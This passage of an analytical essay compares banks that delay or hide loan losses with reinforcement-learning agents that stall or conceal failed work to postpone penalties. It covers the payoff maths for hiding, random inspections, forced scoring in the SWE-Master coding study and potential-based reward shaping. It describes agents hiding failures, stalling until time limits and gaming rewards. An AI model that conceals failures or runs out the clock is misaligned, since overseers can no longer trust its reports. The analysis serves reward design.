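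Blattner and colleagues compared lending to the same firm by different banks, so demand for credit could explain the extra lending only if firms wanted more from the affected banks alone, and only between the announcement and the deadline.

The banks' two motives are harder to separate. They wanted to report more capital, and they expected the government to cover any remaining shortfall at the deadline, which it did. The second motive resembles the three-builder example, with taxpayers in place of depositors.

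The extra credit mostly delayed repayment problems at the favoured firms, whose overdue debts began to rise after the deadline. In 2019, Blattner and colleagues estimated that the shift in lending accounted for close to 20% of the fall in Portugal's productivity in 2012. That estimate leaves out wider effects on the economy, such as changes in prices and wages. The published version, *When Losses Turn into Loans* (2023), puts the share at about 22%.

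The jump in under-reporting is the most important result for anyone designing a scoring rule. The new requirement made a recorded loss more costly, but banks still decided how to report the number of months a loan was overdue. Under-reporting rose even though supervisors were running special inspections of the largest banking groups in the same period.

The same thing can happen to an agent. Suppose an agent with a failed result can admit it and lose L, or hide it at a cost of k. A check finds a hidden failure with probability q, and the agent then loses L plus a surcharge s. Without discounting, hiding is better when

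L > (qs + k)/(1 − q)

With k = 3, s = 5 and q = 50%, the threshold is 11, so at the usual penalty of 10 the agent does better by admitting the failure. If the designer raises the penalty to 20, the agent loses 20 by admitting the failure and 15.5 on average by hiding it, so hiding becomes the better choice. The designer could make admission the better choice again by raising the surcharge s above 14, or by adding a check that finds 75% of hidden failures, which would move the threshold to 27.

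A bank that must meet a capital ratio can do so by making fewer loans, which is one reason healthy Portuguese firms lost credit. Blattner and colleagues suggest requiring a fixed amount of capital instead. That would remove the reward for cutting good loans, but banks would still have a reason to hide losses, because recording a loss would reduce their capital.

### Delay outside a crisis

Japan and Portugal both had weak banks in a slump. In *Evergreening*, Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez (2021) argue that neither condition is necessary for banks to put off losses. In their model the bank never fails and has no regulator, and everyone has full information. But the bank already holds the firm's old debt, and it knows that the terms of the next loan affect whether the firm defaults.

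Suppose the builder will default unless the bank offers a new loan at a low rate. The low rate would cost the bank 1 in lost interest, but a default would cost it 6, so the bank saves 5 by making the offer. A rival bank with no existing loan to the builder would lose 1 by making the same offer. A firm that owes more or is less productive is closer to default, so it can get better terms than a healthy one.

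This bank is avoiding the loss itself and not just the record of it, so stricter accounting wouldn't stop the lending.

The US evidence in the same paper does involve record-keeping. Large American banks estimate the risk of each business loan for their supervisors. Banks with little capital to spare systematically gave lower estimates and lent relatively more to the borrowers whose risk they had understated. This pattern appeared only for firms that were unproductive or already owed a lot, even outside a recession.

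In a larger version of the model, evergreening lowers productivity by about 0.3%, but cheaper credit also raises investment, so total output hardly changes.

Commercial property has been the main test case since the pandemic. Remote work emptied offices, and rising interest rates cut the value of banks' bonds. *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* (Crosignani and Prazad, 2024) compares mortgages on similar commercial real estate (CRE) in the same postal area. It classes a mortgage as distressed if the property earns less than it did when the bank made the loan.

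| Distressed mortgages | Average | Difference at weakly capitalised banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | 4.8% | −0.9 points |
| Actual defaults | 1.8% | −0.5 points |
| Extensions | 2.2% | +0.2 points |

*Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, by Crosignani and Prazad, found that weakly capitalised banks extended distressed loans to preserve capital. The pattern was absent from 2016 to 2021 and appeared once interest rates rose in 2022. Crosignani and Prazad estimated that the extensions reduced new commercial mortgage lending by about 5%. They also warned of a "maturity wall", as mortgages due within three years grew from 16% of bank capital at the end of 2020 to 27% at the end of 2023. A June 2026 revision still finds that weakly capitalised banks extended distressed loans to preserve capital, and adds that they granted payment relief.

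Glancy (2026), in *Pretend or Amend?*, used the same kind of supervisory data and found little sign overall that banks extended loans to put off recording losses. Banks extended roughly half of the loans that came due between 2023 and 2025, a slightly larger share than before the pandemic but a smaller one than in its first months. They were less likely to extend loans on properties that earned little relative to the debt.

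The terms of the extensions are harder to explain as concealment. Banks more often asked for part of the loan back, extra guarantees or a higher interest rate, and they were strictest with risky loans. A bank that only wanted to avoid recording a default would have to be lenient with the weakest borrowers, or they would default anyway. Loans extended in this period were also later repaid slightly better, relative to other loans, than those extended before the pandemic.

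The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Crosignani and Prazad compare weak banks with strong ones, and an extra 0.2 percentage points on a rate of 2.2% would barely change Glancy's totals. Glancy also compared banks by capital and found no clear difference, but he had few banks and noisy estimates. His measure of capital uses regulatory ratios, while Crosignani and Prazad's subtracts all unrealised losses on bonds. Some of the weakest banks probably did hide losses, but it seems unlikely that most extensions were meant to do so.

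Both studies cover only large banks. According to *Regional Banks and CRE Risks* (2025), late payments on commercial property loans have tripled at large banks since 2019 but remain below 1% at regional banks. The lower rate could mean that regional banks are concealing bad loans or that their loans are better. Glancy cites earlier work attributing much of the difference to better loans, since smaller banks hold few of the riskiest office mortgages.

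### When is leniency the right decision?

A bank is sometimes right to keep lending to a struggling firm. For example, a hotel that had to close in 2020 might owe its bank 10, and selling it at once would bring in 4. If the bank waits a year, there is an 80% chance that the hotel reopens and repays in full, and a 20% chance that the bank recovers only 3. Waiting would bring in 8.6 on average, more than twice as much as selling.

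Some Japanese zombie firms may have been able to recover, like the hotel and unlike the builder. Choudhary and Jain cite work by Fukuda and Nakamura, who argue that Japanese banks revived many such firms and avoided bankruptcies. A firm's poor results at the time of a loan therefore can't prove that the bank was only delaying a loss. The lending may still have been inefficient, because rescuing these firms may have hurt healthy competitors.

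In 2020, many regulators encouraged banks to be patient with borrowers and relaxed some of their own rules. Some economists argued for more evergreening because the pandemic had hit sound firms along with weak ones, and mass bankruptcies would have eliminated jobs and reduced spending elsewhere. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues accept that such support can stabilise an economy in the short run, but warn that it can keep unproductive firms in business afterwards.

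Portugal's experience is another argument for leniency. When regulators there demanded more capital in a downturn, banks hid losses and cut credit to healthy firms, so relaxing a requirement at such times might reduce both problems. But it might also let weak banks put off recording losses for longer, as happened in Japan.

The bank could extend the hotel's loan and still deduct the 1.4 it expects to lose. Hiding the loss keeps the bank's reported capital higher, but it helps the hotel only if the bank would otherwise have cut it off.

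To tell the hotel from the builder, someone other than the bank has to look at the borrower.

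## Do inspections and forced scoring remove the reason to wait?

Inspections and forced scoring remove much of the reason to wait, but only where the inspector can recognise a failure. Neither gives anyone a reason to admit a failure early. When inspectors made Portugal's largest banks record losses, the banks lent less to insolvent firms. In India, a similar review missed many bad loans that banks had disguised. Researchers stabilised a coding agent's training by scoring the work it hadn't submitted, but the agent then took longer to submit.

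### Portugal's inspectors open the loan files

In May 2011 Portugal signed a rescue programme with the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and the ECB. Under the programme, the Bank of Portugal sent inspectors into the country's eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. Supervisors chose the groups by size alone. Two of the inspections covered lending to companies. The first ran from July to November 2012 and looked at construction, real estate and closely linked businesses. The second took place in mid-2013 and covered every sector.

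The inspectors read individual loan files, questioned loan officers and could visit the borrowers. They drew most of their sample at random and extrapolated the results to the rest of the loans. The banks had to add €861 million to their provisions after the 2012 inspection and €1.1 billion after the 2013 one, each a little over 2% of the lending assessed, but nobody told them to stop lending to any particular firm.

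Under-reporting in Portugal could rise between October 2011 and June 2012, when special inspections had already begun, partly because the inspectors were looking at household loans in late 2011. They didn't open the company files until July 2012.

Bonfim and colleagues measured how the company inspections affected lending to "zombie" firms, defined as firms that owe more than their assets are worth. They tracked whether a bank increased its lending to an existing borrower in a given quarter. They combined three comparisons: the same firm's borrowing from inspected and uninspected banks, the same bank's lending to zombies and to other firms, and the same lending relationship before and after the inspection. Combining them separates the effect of the inspection from an inspected bank cutting all its lending or a zombie asking every bank for less.

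After the 2013 inspection, the inspected banks became 3.7 percentage points less likely to increase their lending to a zombie firm. After the 2012 inspection, that likelihood fell by 4.4 points for zombie firms in construction and real estate.

Other summaries of this research give figures that look different. The working paper by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2018), *Inspect what you expect to get respect*, reported a fall of 3 to 6 percentage points, while the published abstract has inspected banks becoming 20% less likely to refinance a zombie. The 20% is a relative figure. In an average quarter, banks increased their lending to about 18% of their existing borrowers, and 3.7 is about a fifth of 18. (The 18% is an average over all borrowers, not only zombies.)

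The inspected banks were much larger than the others, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones, the fall was slightly bigger, at almost 5 points. Zombies also became one to two points more likely to default on an inspected bank within a year, although the evidence for that is weaker.

### Did the banks fear the next inspection?

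The banks may have cut back because they had already recorded the losses and had nothing left to protect, or because they worried about what inspectors would find next time. The difference matters to a designer because, if the threat of inspection is enough, they can inspect only a few attempts.

The 2018 working paper favoured the explanations that banks feared future inspections or had learned something from the inspectors. The published version instead concludes that banks changed their behaviour because they were forced to record losses. The 2012 inspection skipped hotels and restaurants, so banks that feared future inspections should have become stricter with zombie firms in those sectors too, but Bonfim and colleagues found no significant change.

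That test is not conclusive. The estimate for hotels and restaurants is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a fall of two or three points is still possible. The timing also suggests that the banks acted partly in anticipation. In 2012 they didn't change their lending until they had the final report, but in 2013, when they knew how an inspection would hurt them, they started cutting lending as soon as it began.

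The inspections took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours and cost perhaps €10 million. That is small compared with almost €2 billion in extra provisions, but Bonfim and colleagues doubt that supervisors could keep up such inspections permanently.

### Loans the inspectors missed

In 2015 India's central bank began a similar exercise, an asset quality review in which it compared banks' reported bad loans with its own assessment. Since the financial crisis it had allowed banks to restructure loans without classing them as bad, but it withdrew that leniency in April 2015. *Bank Cleanups, Capitalization, and Lending* (Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that the review doubled the share of loans that banks declared delinquent.

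Many other bad loans stayed hidden. *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of the Government of India's 2020–21 economic survey, argues that the reviewers mostly found loans that banks had formally restructured, which the banks had to disclose. A bank could instead make a new loan to a borrower about to default, or lend to a related company that passed the money on to the borrower. The amount of extra bad debt that the reviewers found at a bank was almost unrelated to how much it had lent in these two ways.

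Yes Bank was the extreme case. The reviewers found additional bad loans equal to only about 5% of its lending, while the chapter's two measures of disguised evergreening were 38% and 52%. The bank reported 0.8% of its loans as bad in the 2016 financial year and 16.8% in 2020, by which time it needed a rescue. Some of the loans reported as bad in 2020 may have gone bad after the review, though according to the chapter most dated from the lenient years.

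The chapter relies heavily on Chopra and colleagues, and Subramanian was the government's chief economic adviser when it came out, so the chapter doesn't independently confirm the academic study.

The review also did not shift credit away from weak firms as the Portuguese inspections had. Banks with larger newly discovered losses reduced their lending overall, and most of them lacked the new capital to absorb those losses. The Government of India's regression suggests that these banks barely changed their lending to firms that couldn't cover their interest, while other firms lost credit, although the government describes the lending to those weak firms as rising.

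A later Indian study, *Unearthing Zombies* (Kulkarni, Ritadhi and colleagues, 2020), suggests that banks still had many bad loans to hide. It looked at borrowers that had fallen at least 60 days behind and then received more credit. A bankruptcy law that took effect in December 2016 made banks only 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to class these borrowers as non-performing, relative to other borrowers. Banks still had to start the process themselves, and the law had no visible effect at those with the least capital.

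In February 2018 the central bank issued a surprise order that removed much of this choice, partly by making banks downgrade restructured loans. The increase after the order was 3 to 4 points, and weakly capitalised banks responded too. The published version of *Unearthing Zombies* reports a fivefold improvement in recognition. The order would have uncovered much less if the 2015 review had found everything.

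### Banks that knew the date

Banks can also prepare for an inspection they know is coming. The ECB announced in advance that it would review the assets of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, before it took over their supervision. In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2023) found that the banks under review responded to the announcement by reducing their lending and their holdings of riskier securities. They cut the riskiest securities most, and investors outside the banking system took on the risk. After the review, the banks increased their holdings of riskier securities again.

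The banks did not return to riskier lending, so trying to look safer to the reviewers explains only part of what they did. The difference makes sense because a bank can sell a bond before a review and buy it back afterwards, but would struggle to do that with the builder's loan.

Bangladesh provides a rough test of what happens when inspections weaken. From 2017, supervisors there needed approval from three levels of senior officials to inspect a bank branch, while the rules on capital and provisions stayed the same. *(Hierarchical) Regulatory Forbearance, Credit Evergreening and Zombie Lending* (Hoque, Haque and colleagues, 2026) covers about 170 companies from 2013 to 2020. Troubled banks' lending to zombie firms rose by roughly 67% to 95% relative to other lending (0.5 to 0.7 log points). The banks weren't more likely to make a new loan, so the increase came from larger debts.

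The direction of the change fits the Portuguese results, but the evidence is limited. The estimates for 2015 and 2016 were also higher than the one for 2017, the baseline year, so part of the jump may reflect an unusually low baseline.

### Scoring an agent at random

Now suppose an inspector visits the agent in the running example. Its work has failed beyond repair, ending the episode costs 10, and waiting costs nothing. After each step of waiting, there is a chance *h* of 5% that the software scores the work and ends the episode. If W is the expected cost of waiting forever, then

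W = γ × [hL + (1 − h)W]

which gives

W = γhL / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.495/0.0595, or about 8.3

Inspections remove most of the benefit of waiting, since without them waiting forever carried no penalty. But ending at once carries a penalty of 10, so the agent still does better by waiting. More frequent inspections can't fully remove this advantage, because even if the software is certain to score the work on the next step, the penalty arrives one step later and counts as 9.9.

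The designer can close it by charging more for a failure that an inspection finds than for one the agent admits. With a surcharge *s*, a discovered failure costs L + s, and admitting it at once is better when

γhs > (1 − γ)L

The right-hand side is the 0.1 that the agent gains by postponing the penalty for one step. The left-hand side is the expected surcharge for postponing it. At h = 5%, the surcharge must exceed 2.

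| Chance of inspection per step | Cost of waiting forever, no surcharge | Surcharge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A running cost has the same effect as the surcharge, and the two effects add up. With a running cost of 0.05 per step, a surcharge of about 1 is enough at h = 5%.

Only inspections that recognise the failure count towards *h*. If the inspector spots a hopeless attempt half the time, the effective chance falls to 2.5% and the surcharge has to double to about 4. No surcharge is large enough to deter stalling that the inspector never recognises, like the disguised loans in India.

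The timing also has to be unpredictable. Suppose the software scores the work every 20 steps, the same average rate as a 5% chance per step. An agent that fails just after one check can wait 19 steps and admit the failure right before the next. Its discounted penalty is then 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3. Since the agent never incurs the surcharge, raising it makes no difference.

If no score is recorded at the cut-off, an agent can gain by waiting even without discounting. With five steps left and a 5% chance of inspection at each, it has a 77% chance of reaching the end uninspected, and the surcharge would have to exceed 34 to make admission the better choice. Forced scoring at the cut-off removes that advantage without so large a surcharge, but an undiscounted agent still loses nothing by waiting unless there is a surcharge or a penalty that accrues while it waits.

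A bank can react to the threat of an inspection, as the Portuguese banks may have done in 2013, but training changes an agent's policy only through the scores it receives. Rare inspections with a huge surcharge might therefore produce the right average penalty and still change the policy very slowly, because most episodes in which the agent stalls would go unpunished.

### Forced scoring for a coding agent

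In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. They first trained it to imitate successful repairs by stronger models, then used a version of GRPO in which it made four attempts at each bug. Each attempt could last up to 150 turns or 90 minutes. A patch (a set of changes to the code) scored 1 if the patched program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

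Early in this second stage, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, time or tokens before the agent submitted anything, because the agent kept writing and changing tests. All these attempts scored 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. But when the researchers tested the code the agent had left behind, they found that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the bug, so almost 5% of all attempts scored 0 despite containing a working fix.

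Song and colleagues attribute the unsubmitted patches to underconfidence and to tests the agent had written that were too strict for its own patches to pass. This can't fully explain it, since three-quarters of the unsubmitted patches were wrong. The average reward started at about 0.35, so these patches were less likely to be right than a typical attempt, and some doubt about them was reasonable. But withholding them didn't protect the agent from a penalty, because a wrong patch and a missing one both scored 0.

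The researchers also tried masking the unfinished attempts, as DeepSWE's developers had done. The reward fell continuously and training collapsed again. They suspect their results differ from DeepSWE's because of their different starting point. DeepSWE had no imitation stage and trained on easier tasks.

Forced scoring worked better. When an attempt hit a limit, the software submitted the code as it stood and ran the tests:

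| How the attempt ends | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | 1 | 0 |
| The software submits at the limit | 0.5 | 0 |

After every turn, the software also told the agent how many turns it had left. The researchers still masked attempts that failed because of faults in the computers running the code, which had nothing to do with the agent's choices.

With these changes, the reward rose steadily. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, the model solved 61.4% of the tasks, up from 57.8% after the imitation stage. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 27.6% to 33.4%. It's unclear how much of these gains came from forced scoring, because the researchers compared it with masking during training but didn't compare the finished models' test results.

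The agent also took longer to submit. The average attempt grew from about 94 turns after the imitation stage to 111 after reinforcement learning, and attempts now most often lasted 120–140 of the 150 turns allowed. Song and colleagues interpret this as more thorough debugging, which fits with the agent running commands and editing code more often and solving more tasks.

But the reward favours late submission whether or not the extra work is useful. Extra turns carry no penalty as long as the agent submits before the limit, and the counter shows exactly when it will reach that limit. When the researchers tested the model with different limits, its success rate began to level off at around 125 turns, so turns beyond that added little.

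Forced scoring removes the protection that masking gives an agent with a bad patch, because a failed patch now counts against the model even if the agent runs out of time. But a hopeless patch scores 0 whether the agent gives up on turn 10 or runs to the limit, so the agent has no reason to give up early. A penalty of 0.001 per turn would create one, because giving up on turn 10 would then score −0.01 and running to the limit would score −0.15.

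The half credit also has a side effect. If 24.3% of the cut-off attempts in the earlier worked example would pass, one update raises the probability of a cut-off by about 0.0067 per unit of learning rate, compared with 0.012 under full masking and 0.0016 if every cut-off counts as a failure. The increase is larger than when every cut-off counts as a failure because good patches now earn credit without being submitted. Reducing the credit to zero would remove this incentive, but it would also restore the reward under which training first collapsed.

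### Which unfinished work can be scored?

Forced scoring suits bug repair because the program is always in some state that the software can test. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a coding system in which one tool saves the agent's changes to a file and a separate command submits them. An agent that runs out of turns between the two steps leaves a finished but unscored patch, which a designer could easily have the software test.

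Research tasks are harder to stop halfway. *SCAD* (2026) uses a milder form of forced submission, in which a main agent delegates questions to sub-agents. When a sub-agent gets close to its token budget, the software tells it to keep its strongest evidence, explain what remains unfinished and submit a report. If it doesn't, the software passes on the sub-agent's last response. This saves partial findings that would otherwise be lost, but someone still has to judge the value of an unfinished investigation.

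Other designers give all unfinished work the same score instead of grading it. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, grades finished attempts against a rubric, a list of criteria. Attempts that run out of tokens are too incomplete to grade reliably, so they all receive −0.5. With a fixed penalty like this, an agent does better by not finishing whenever its finished answer would score lower than the penalty. In *RUBAS*, this would happen if an answer earned nothing on the rubric and lost 0.6 for having no written reasoning.

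Designers can also reward partial progress, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) does by giving coding agents credit for milestones they reach during a repair. Attempts grew longer during training under every reward the researchers tried, mainly because training gave difficult tasks more retries. They grew most when only the final result counted, and more slowly with milestone credit. This could mean that partial scores discourage stalling, but the researchers measured only how long the agents worked, not whether the extra work was hopeless.

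Any score given midway has to distinguish hopeless work from work that is unfinished but sound. If each step has a 5% chance of inspection, a sound 50-step job has a 92% chance of being inspected at least once before it is done. An inspector who treated incomplete work as failed would penalise nearly all such jobs, and the agent would learn to avoid long tasks or rush them.

The Portuguese inspectors didn't have this problem because they checked whether the bank had set aside enough for likely losses, not whether a borrower had already repaid. A check on the present state alone would also have missed the paused game of *Tetris*. The program hadn't lost when it paused, so an inspector would have needed to look one piece ahead to count the loss.

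## Does recording expected losses early remove the reason to wait?

Recording expected losses early removes only part of a bank's reason to wait, because the bank usually estimates the losses itself. For a trained agent, the closest equivalent is a penalty as soon as its work fails. The standard way of adding such a penalty leaves waiting just as attractive as before, though a designer can change that by breaking one of the method's conditions.

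### One loan in three stages

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 and international regulators blamed much of the turmoil on late provisions for loan losses. Standard-setters then replaced the rule that had banks wait for evidence of a loss before recording it. The international replacement, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018, and its US counterpart, CECL (current expected credit losses), took effect in 2020.

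Under CECL, a bank provides for the losses it expects over a loan's whole life from the day it makes the loan. IFRS 9 gets there in three stages, as Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues explain in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (2022). Suppose that a default on the builder's loan of 10 would cost the bank 6:

| State of the builder's loan | Provision under the older rule | Provision under IFRS 9 |
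|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: healthy, 1% chance of default within 12 months | 0 | 0.06 |
| Stage 2: much riskier than at the start, 8% chance of default over its life | 0 | 0.48 |
| Stage 3: the business has collapsed | 6 | 6 |

The main change is Stage 2. Moving a loan there multiplies the provision by about eight on average, as in this example. Stage 3 covers loans that already required provisions under the older rules.

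A provision of 0.48 is right on average. If the bank has 100 loans like this one, about 8 will default, and the losses of about 48 will match the provisions of 48. But when one builder collapses, another 5.52 has to come out of profits. A large bank can offset that with provisions it no longer needs for the borrowers that survived. A small bank with one big failing loan can't, so it gains almost as much as before from hiding the collapse.

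### Was the old rule to blame?

Banks may not have wanted to record losses early even where they could. In *Accounting for Financial Stability*, Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020) studied 237 US banks during the financial crisis. At the height of the crisis, the banks' provisions and write-offs were small compared with the losses market participants expected, and those expectations turned out to be broadly right.

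The old rule could explain this, since it didn't let banks provide for losses that hadn't happened yet. But the banks were free to tell investors about expected losses in other ways, such as in the notes to their accounts, and very rarely did.

Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. In its 2014 review, the ECB assessed loans under the accounting rules then in force and still found that banks had overvalued them. The corrections were related to how tight a bank's capital was. So at least some of the delay came from the banks' incentives, which a new rule would not remove.

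Auditors may have added to the delay. John Dugan, then head of the US regulator of national banks, complained in 2009 that auditors read the old rule strictly and wouldn't accept provisions based on judgement. Some small banks said their examiners wanted bigger reserves while their auditors wanted smaller ones.

*The Effects of Auditors and Regulators on Bank Financial Reporting* (Nicoletti, 2015) studied private US banks with assets below $500 million, for which an outside audit was mostly voluntary. Between 1997 and 2005, banks with a lenient regulator and no auditor were slow to make provisions. An audit or a strict regulator made them faster, and the study found no sign that the two conflicted on average.

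But the conflict did appear when losses began to rise above their historical level. Among banks with strict regulators, those with an auditor then made provisions later than those without one. That is when early provisions matter most, so Dugan's complaint seems to have been right about downturns and wrong about ordinary years. (The sample ends before the crisis he was complaining about.)

Under an expected-loss rule, a provision no longer needs proof that a loss has occurred. This removes the auditors' main objection, but also gives them less to check.

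### Banks that rate their own borrowers

Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues studied what German banks did with this freedom. Banks with shares or bonds listed on a regulated market had to adopt IFRS 9, while other banks kept the old German rules. Many firms borrowed from both kinds of bank, and every bank reported its own rating of each borrower to the central bank. The researchers could therefore compare how the two kinds of bank rated the same firm at the same time.

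From 2016, as banks prepared for IFRS 9, those adopting it became 7.3 percentage points less likely than other banks to rate a borrower they shared as Stage 2. This drop equaled about half of the Stage 2 loans they had started with and cut the intended increase in provisions by around 24%.

The differences clustered around the investment-grade line, the rating below which a downgraded loan moves to Stage 2. They were smaller further from the line and at well-capitalised banks. The line had no other direct effect on required capital, so the pattern is hard to explain without the provisions. The banks mostly avoided downgrades and seldom upgraded loans already in Stage 2. A missing downgrade is easier to overlook than an upgrade, which needs a reason.

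The new rule also changed lending, where it worked more as its designers hoped. The adopting banks were 11.2 percentage points more likely than the others to end their relationship with a risky Stage 1 borrower before a downgrade. They weren't more likely to drop borrowers already in Stage 2. Dropping risky borrowers early made the banks safer, though some firms near the Stage 2 threshold probably lost credit.

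These results come from the period before the new rule took effect, not from a recession under it. When the pandemic began, the ECB chose not to enforce the new provisions strictly. Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues consider this consistent with banks having set aside too little beforehand, but in such a sudden slump a regulator might have made the same choice even if banks had been well prepared.

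### India's minimums, and losses that don't reach capital

India will adopt a version that leaves banks less discretion from April 2027. The Reserve Bank of India's *Asset Classification, Provisioning and Income Recognition Directions* (2026) use the same three stages, and a loan counts as Stage 2 once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless the bank has documented evidence that the risk hasn't risen much. According to Rediff Money's *RBI: ECL Implementation from April 2027* (2026), banks asked for more time to build their databases and models, but the central bank refused.

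The directions also set minimum provisions, whatever a bank's model predicts. For most loans to companies, the minimum is 0.4% in Stage 1 and 5% in Stage 2, or 0.04 and 0.5 on a loan of 10. In Stage 3 the minimum rises with time, which makes it a kind of deadline.

The minimums limit how far a bank can understate a loss within a stage, but they don't determine which stage a loan belongs in. The step from 0.04 to 0.5 gives Indian banks the same reason to avoid downgrades that German banks had. The 30-day test would also miss the builder, who is never overdue. The directions list concessions to a borrower in difficulty as a possible sign of Stage 3, but a supervisor would have to recognise the new loan as a concession, and India's 2015 review often missed disguised lending of that kind.

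Indian banks can spread the effect on their regulatory capital over several years. In the first year, a bank may add back up to four-fifths of the initial increase in provisions, after tax, to its regulatory capital. The share falls each year and reaches zero after March 2031. If the new rules increase a bank's provisions by 1 after tax, its accounts show the whole loss immediately, but its regulatory capital may fall by only 0.2 at first. The rating agency ICRA expects a moderate effect on capital overall, according to *RBI releases final ECL framework* (2026).

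A prudential filter is a rule that keeps a recorded loss out of regulatory capital, to stop banks from dumping assets all at once in a crisis. Bischof, Laux and Leuz studied filters for losses on securities that banks hold at market value and may sell. Where these losses counted against capital, banks that suffered them were more inclined to cut dividends, reduce risk or raise new capital. The link was weaker where a filter applied.

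This is a correlation across countries and periods, but it suggests that a bank responds to a recorded loss largely because the loss reduces its capital. India's filter will at least expire on a fixed schedule, and banks that use it must also publish what their capital would be without it.

### A provision for an agent

The closest thing to a provision in reinforcement learning is reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach an agent to go round in circles collecting the same bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced a form that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

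F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of three steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For N steps the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as Grześ shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent's actions cannot change. In an endless episode γᴺ shrinks towards zero, which has the same effect. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

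In the running example, let Φ be 0 while the work is sound, −10 once it has failed, and 0 after the episode ends. The step into failure then adds 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9 to the reward. Ending the episode adds +10, which cancels the final penalty. The agent therefore takes the loss when the work fails, and admitting the failure adds no further loss.

That looks like what a bank regulator would want, but each step of waiting now brings an extra 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1. This is exactly what the agent used to save by postponing a penalty of 10 for one step. With a running cost of 0.05, the returns from the failing state are:

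| Policy | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| End now | −10 | 0 |
| Wait 1 step, then end | −9.95 | 0.05 |
| Wait 100 steps, then end | −6.8 | 3.2 |
| Wait forever | −5 | 5 |

Every number in the last column is 10 higher than the one beside it, so waiting forever is still best. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against a common misreading of the theorem. Single steps in a loop can bring positive shaping rewards, as waiting does here. The theorem guarantees only that looping gains nothing relative to the original rewards, which already favoured waiting.

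*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves the same result for undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Shaping wouldn't affect some training methods. In GRPO with undiscounted total rewards, for example, shaping adds the same constant to every attempt at a problem, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

### Why a bank responds differently

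Early recording does help an agent that gives too much weight to its next reward. If the running cost rises to 0.2, ending becomes the best policy. Without shaping, an agent that looks only one reward ahead compares −0.2 for waiting with −10 for ending, so it waits. With shaping, it compares −0.1 for waiting with 0 for ending, so it ends.

An agent that is still learning has a similar weakness because it doesn't yet know where its actions lead. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that, for simple learners that store one value for each pair of state and action, shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the first guess at those values. Shaping can therefore prevent stalling caused by poor foresight, but not stalling that is the best policy under the agent's rewards.

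Bank managers and regulators are closer to the short-sighted agent, since they respond to the recorded figure itself. When the builder's bank records its loss and its capital falls from 8 to 2, the regulator can step in immediately. The bank then has little left to protect by keeping the loan alive. Bonfim and colleagues give this explanation for the change in lending after Portugal's inspections. The bank also recovers none of the loss by waiting another month, unlike the agent, which gets a little of its loss back under the shaping formula each time it waits.

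### Two ways to make the recorded loss count

The guarantee depends on setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ gives an example in which leaving it nonzero makes the agent choose the wrong state. The agent can finish in one state for a reward of 100 or in another for no reward. If the potentials of those states are 10 and 1,000 respectively, the agent prefers the unrewarded state at any discount factor above about 0.1. Grześ also applies the zero-potential condition to episodes that stop at a step limit.

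A designer who wants to discourage stalling can ignore that condition at the cut-off and leave the recorded loss in place. Take γ = 1, a running cost of 0.05 and an unscored cut-off 100 steps away. Counting from the failing state, the returns are:

| Treatment of the recorded loss | End now | Run to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −10 | −5 |
| Reversed at the cut-off | 0 | 5 |
| Left in place at the cut-off | 0 | −5 |

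Ending is now the better choice. The effect is the same as forced scoring with the potential as the score, and it has the same limits. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the loss to only −3.7 by the cut-off, so the agent still does better by waiting.

The learning code can also undo the effect of recording the loss early. When an attempt is cut off, the code may add an estimate of later rewards, which is correct for an external time limit. That estimate includes the later reversal of the recorded loss. Masking the attempt removes the recorded loss along with everything else in it.

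The other condition, noted in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), is that shaping must use the same discount factor as the return. Suppose the designer leaves it out of the shaping term and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent still discounts at 0.99. Shaping then adds 0 instead of 0.1 for each step spent waiting in the failing state. Ending returns 0, waiting one step returns −0.05 and waiting forever returns −5, so any positive running cost makes ending best.

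In effect, the agent pays 1% interest per step on its recorded loss. This also repairs the timing of honest work. If each step has a chance p of fixing the program, which returns the potential to 0 and later earns G, trying once more is worthwhile when

c < p(L + γG)

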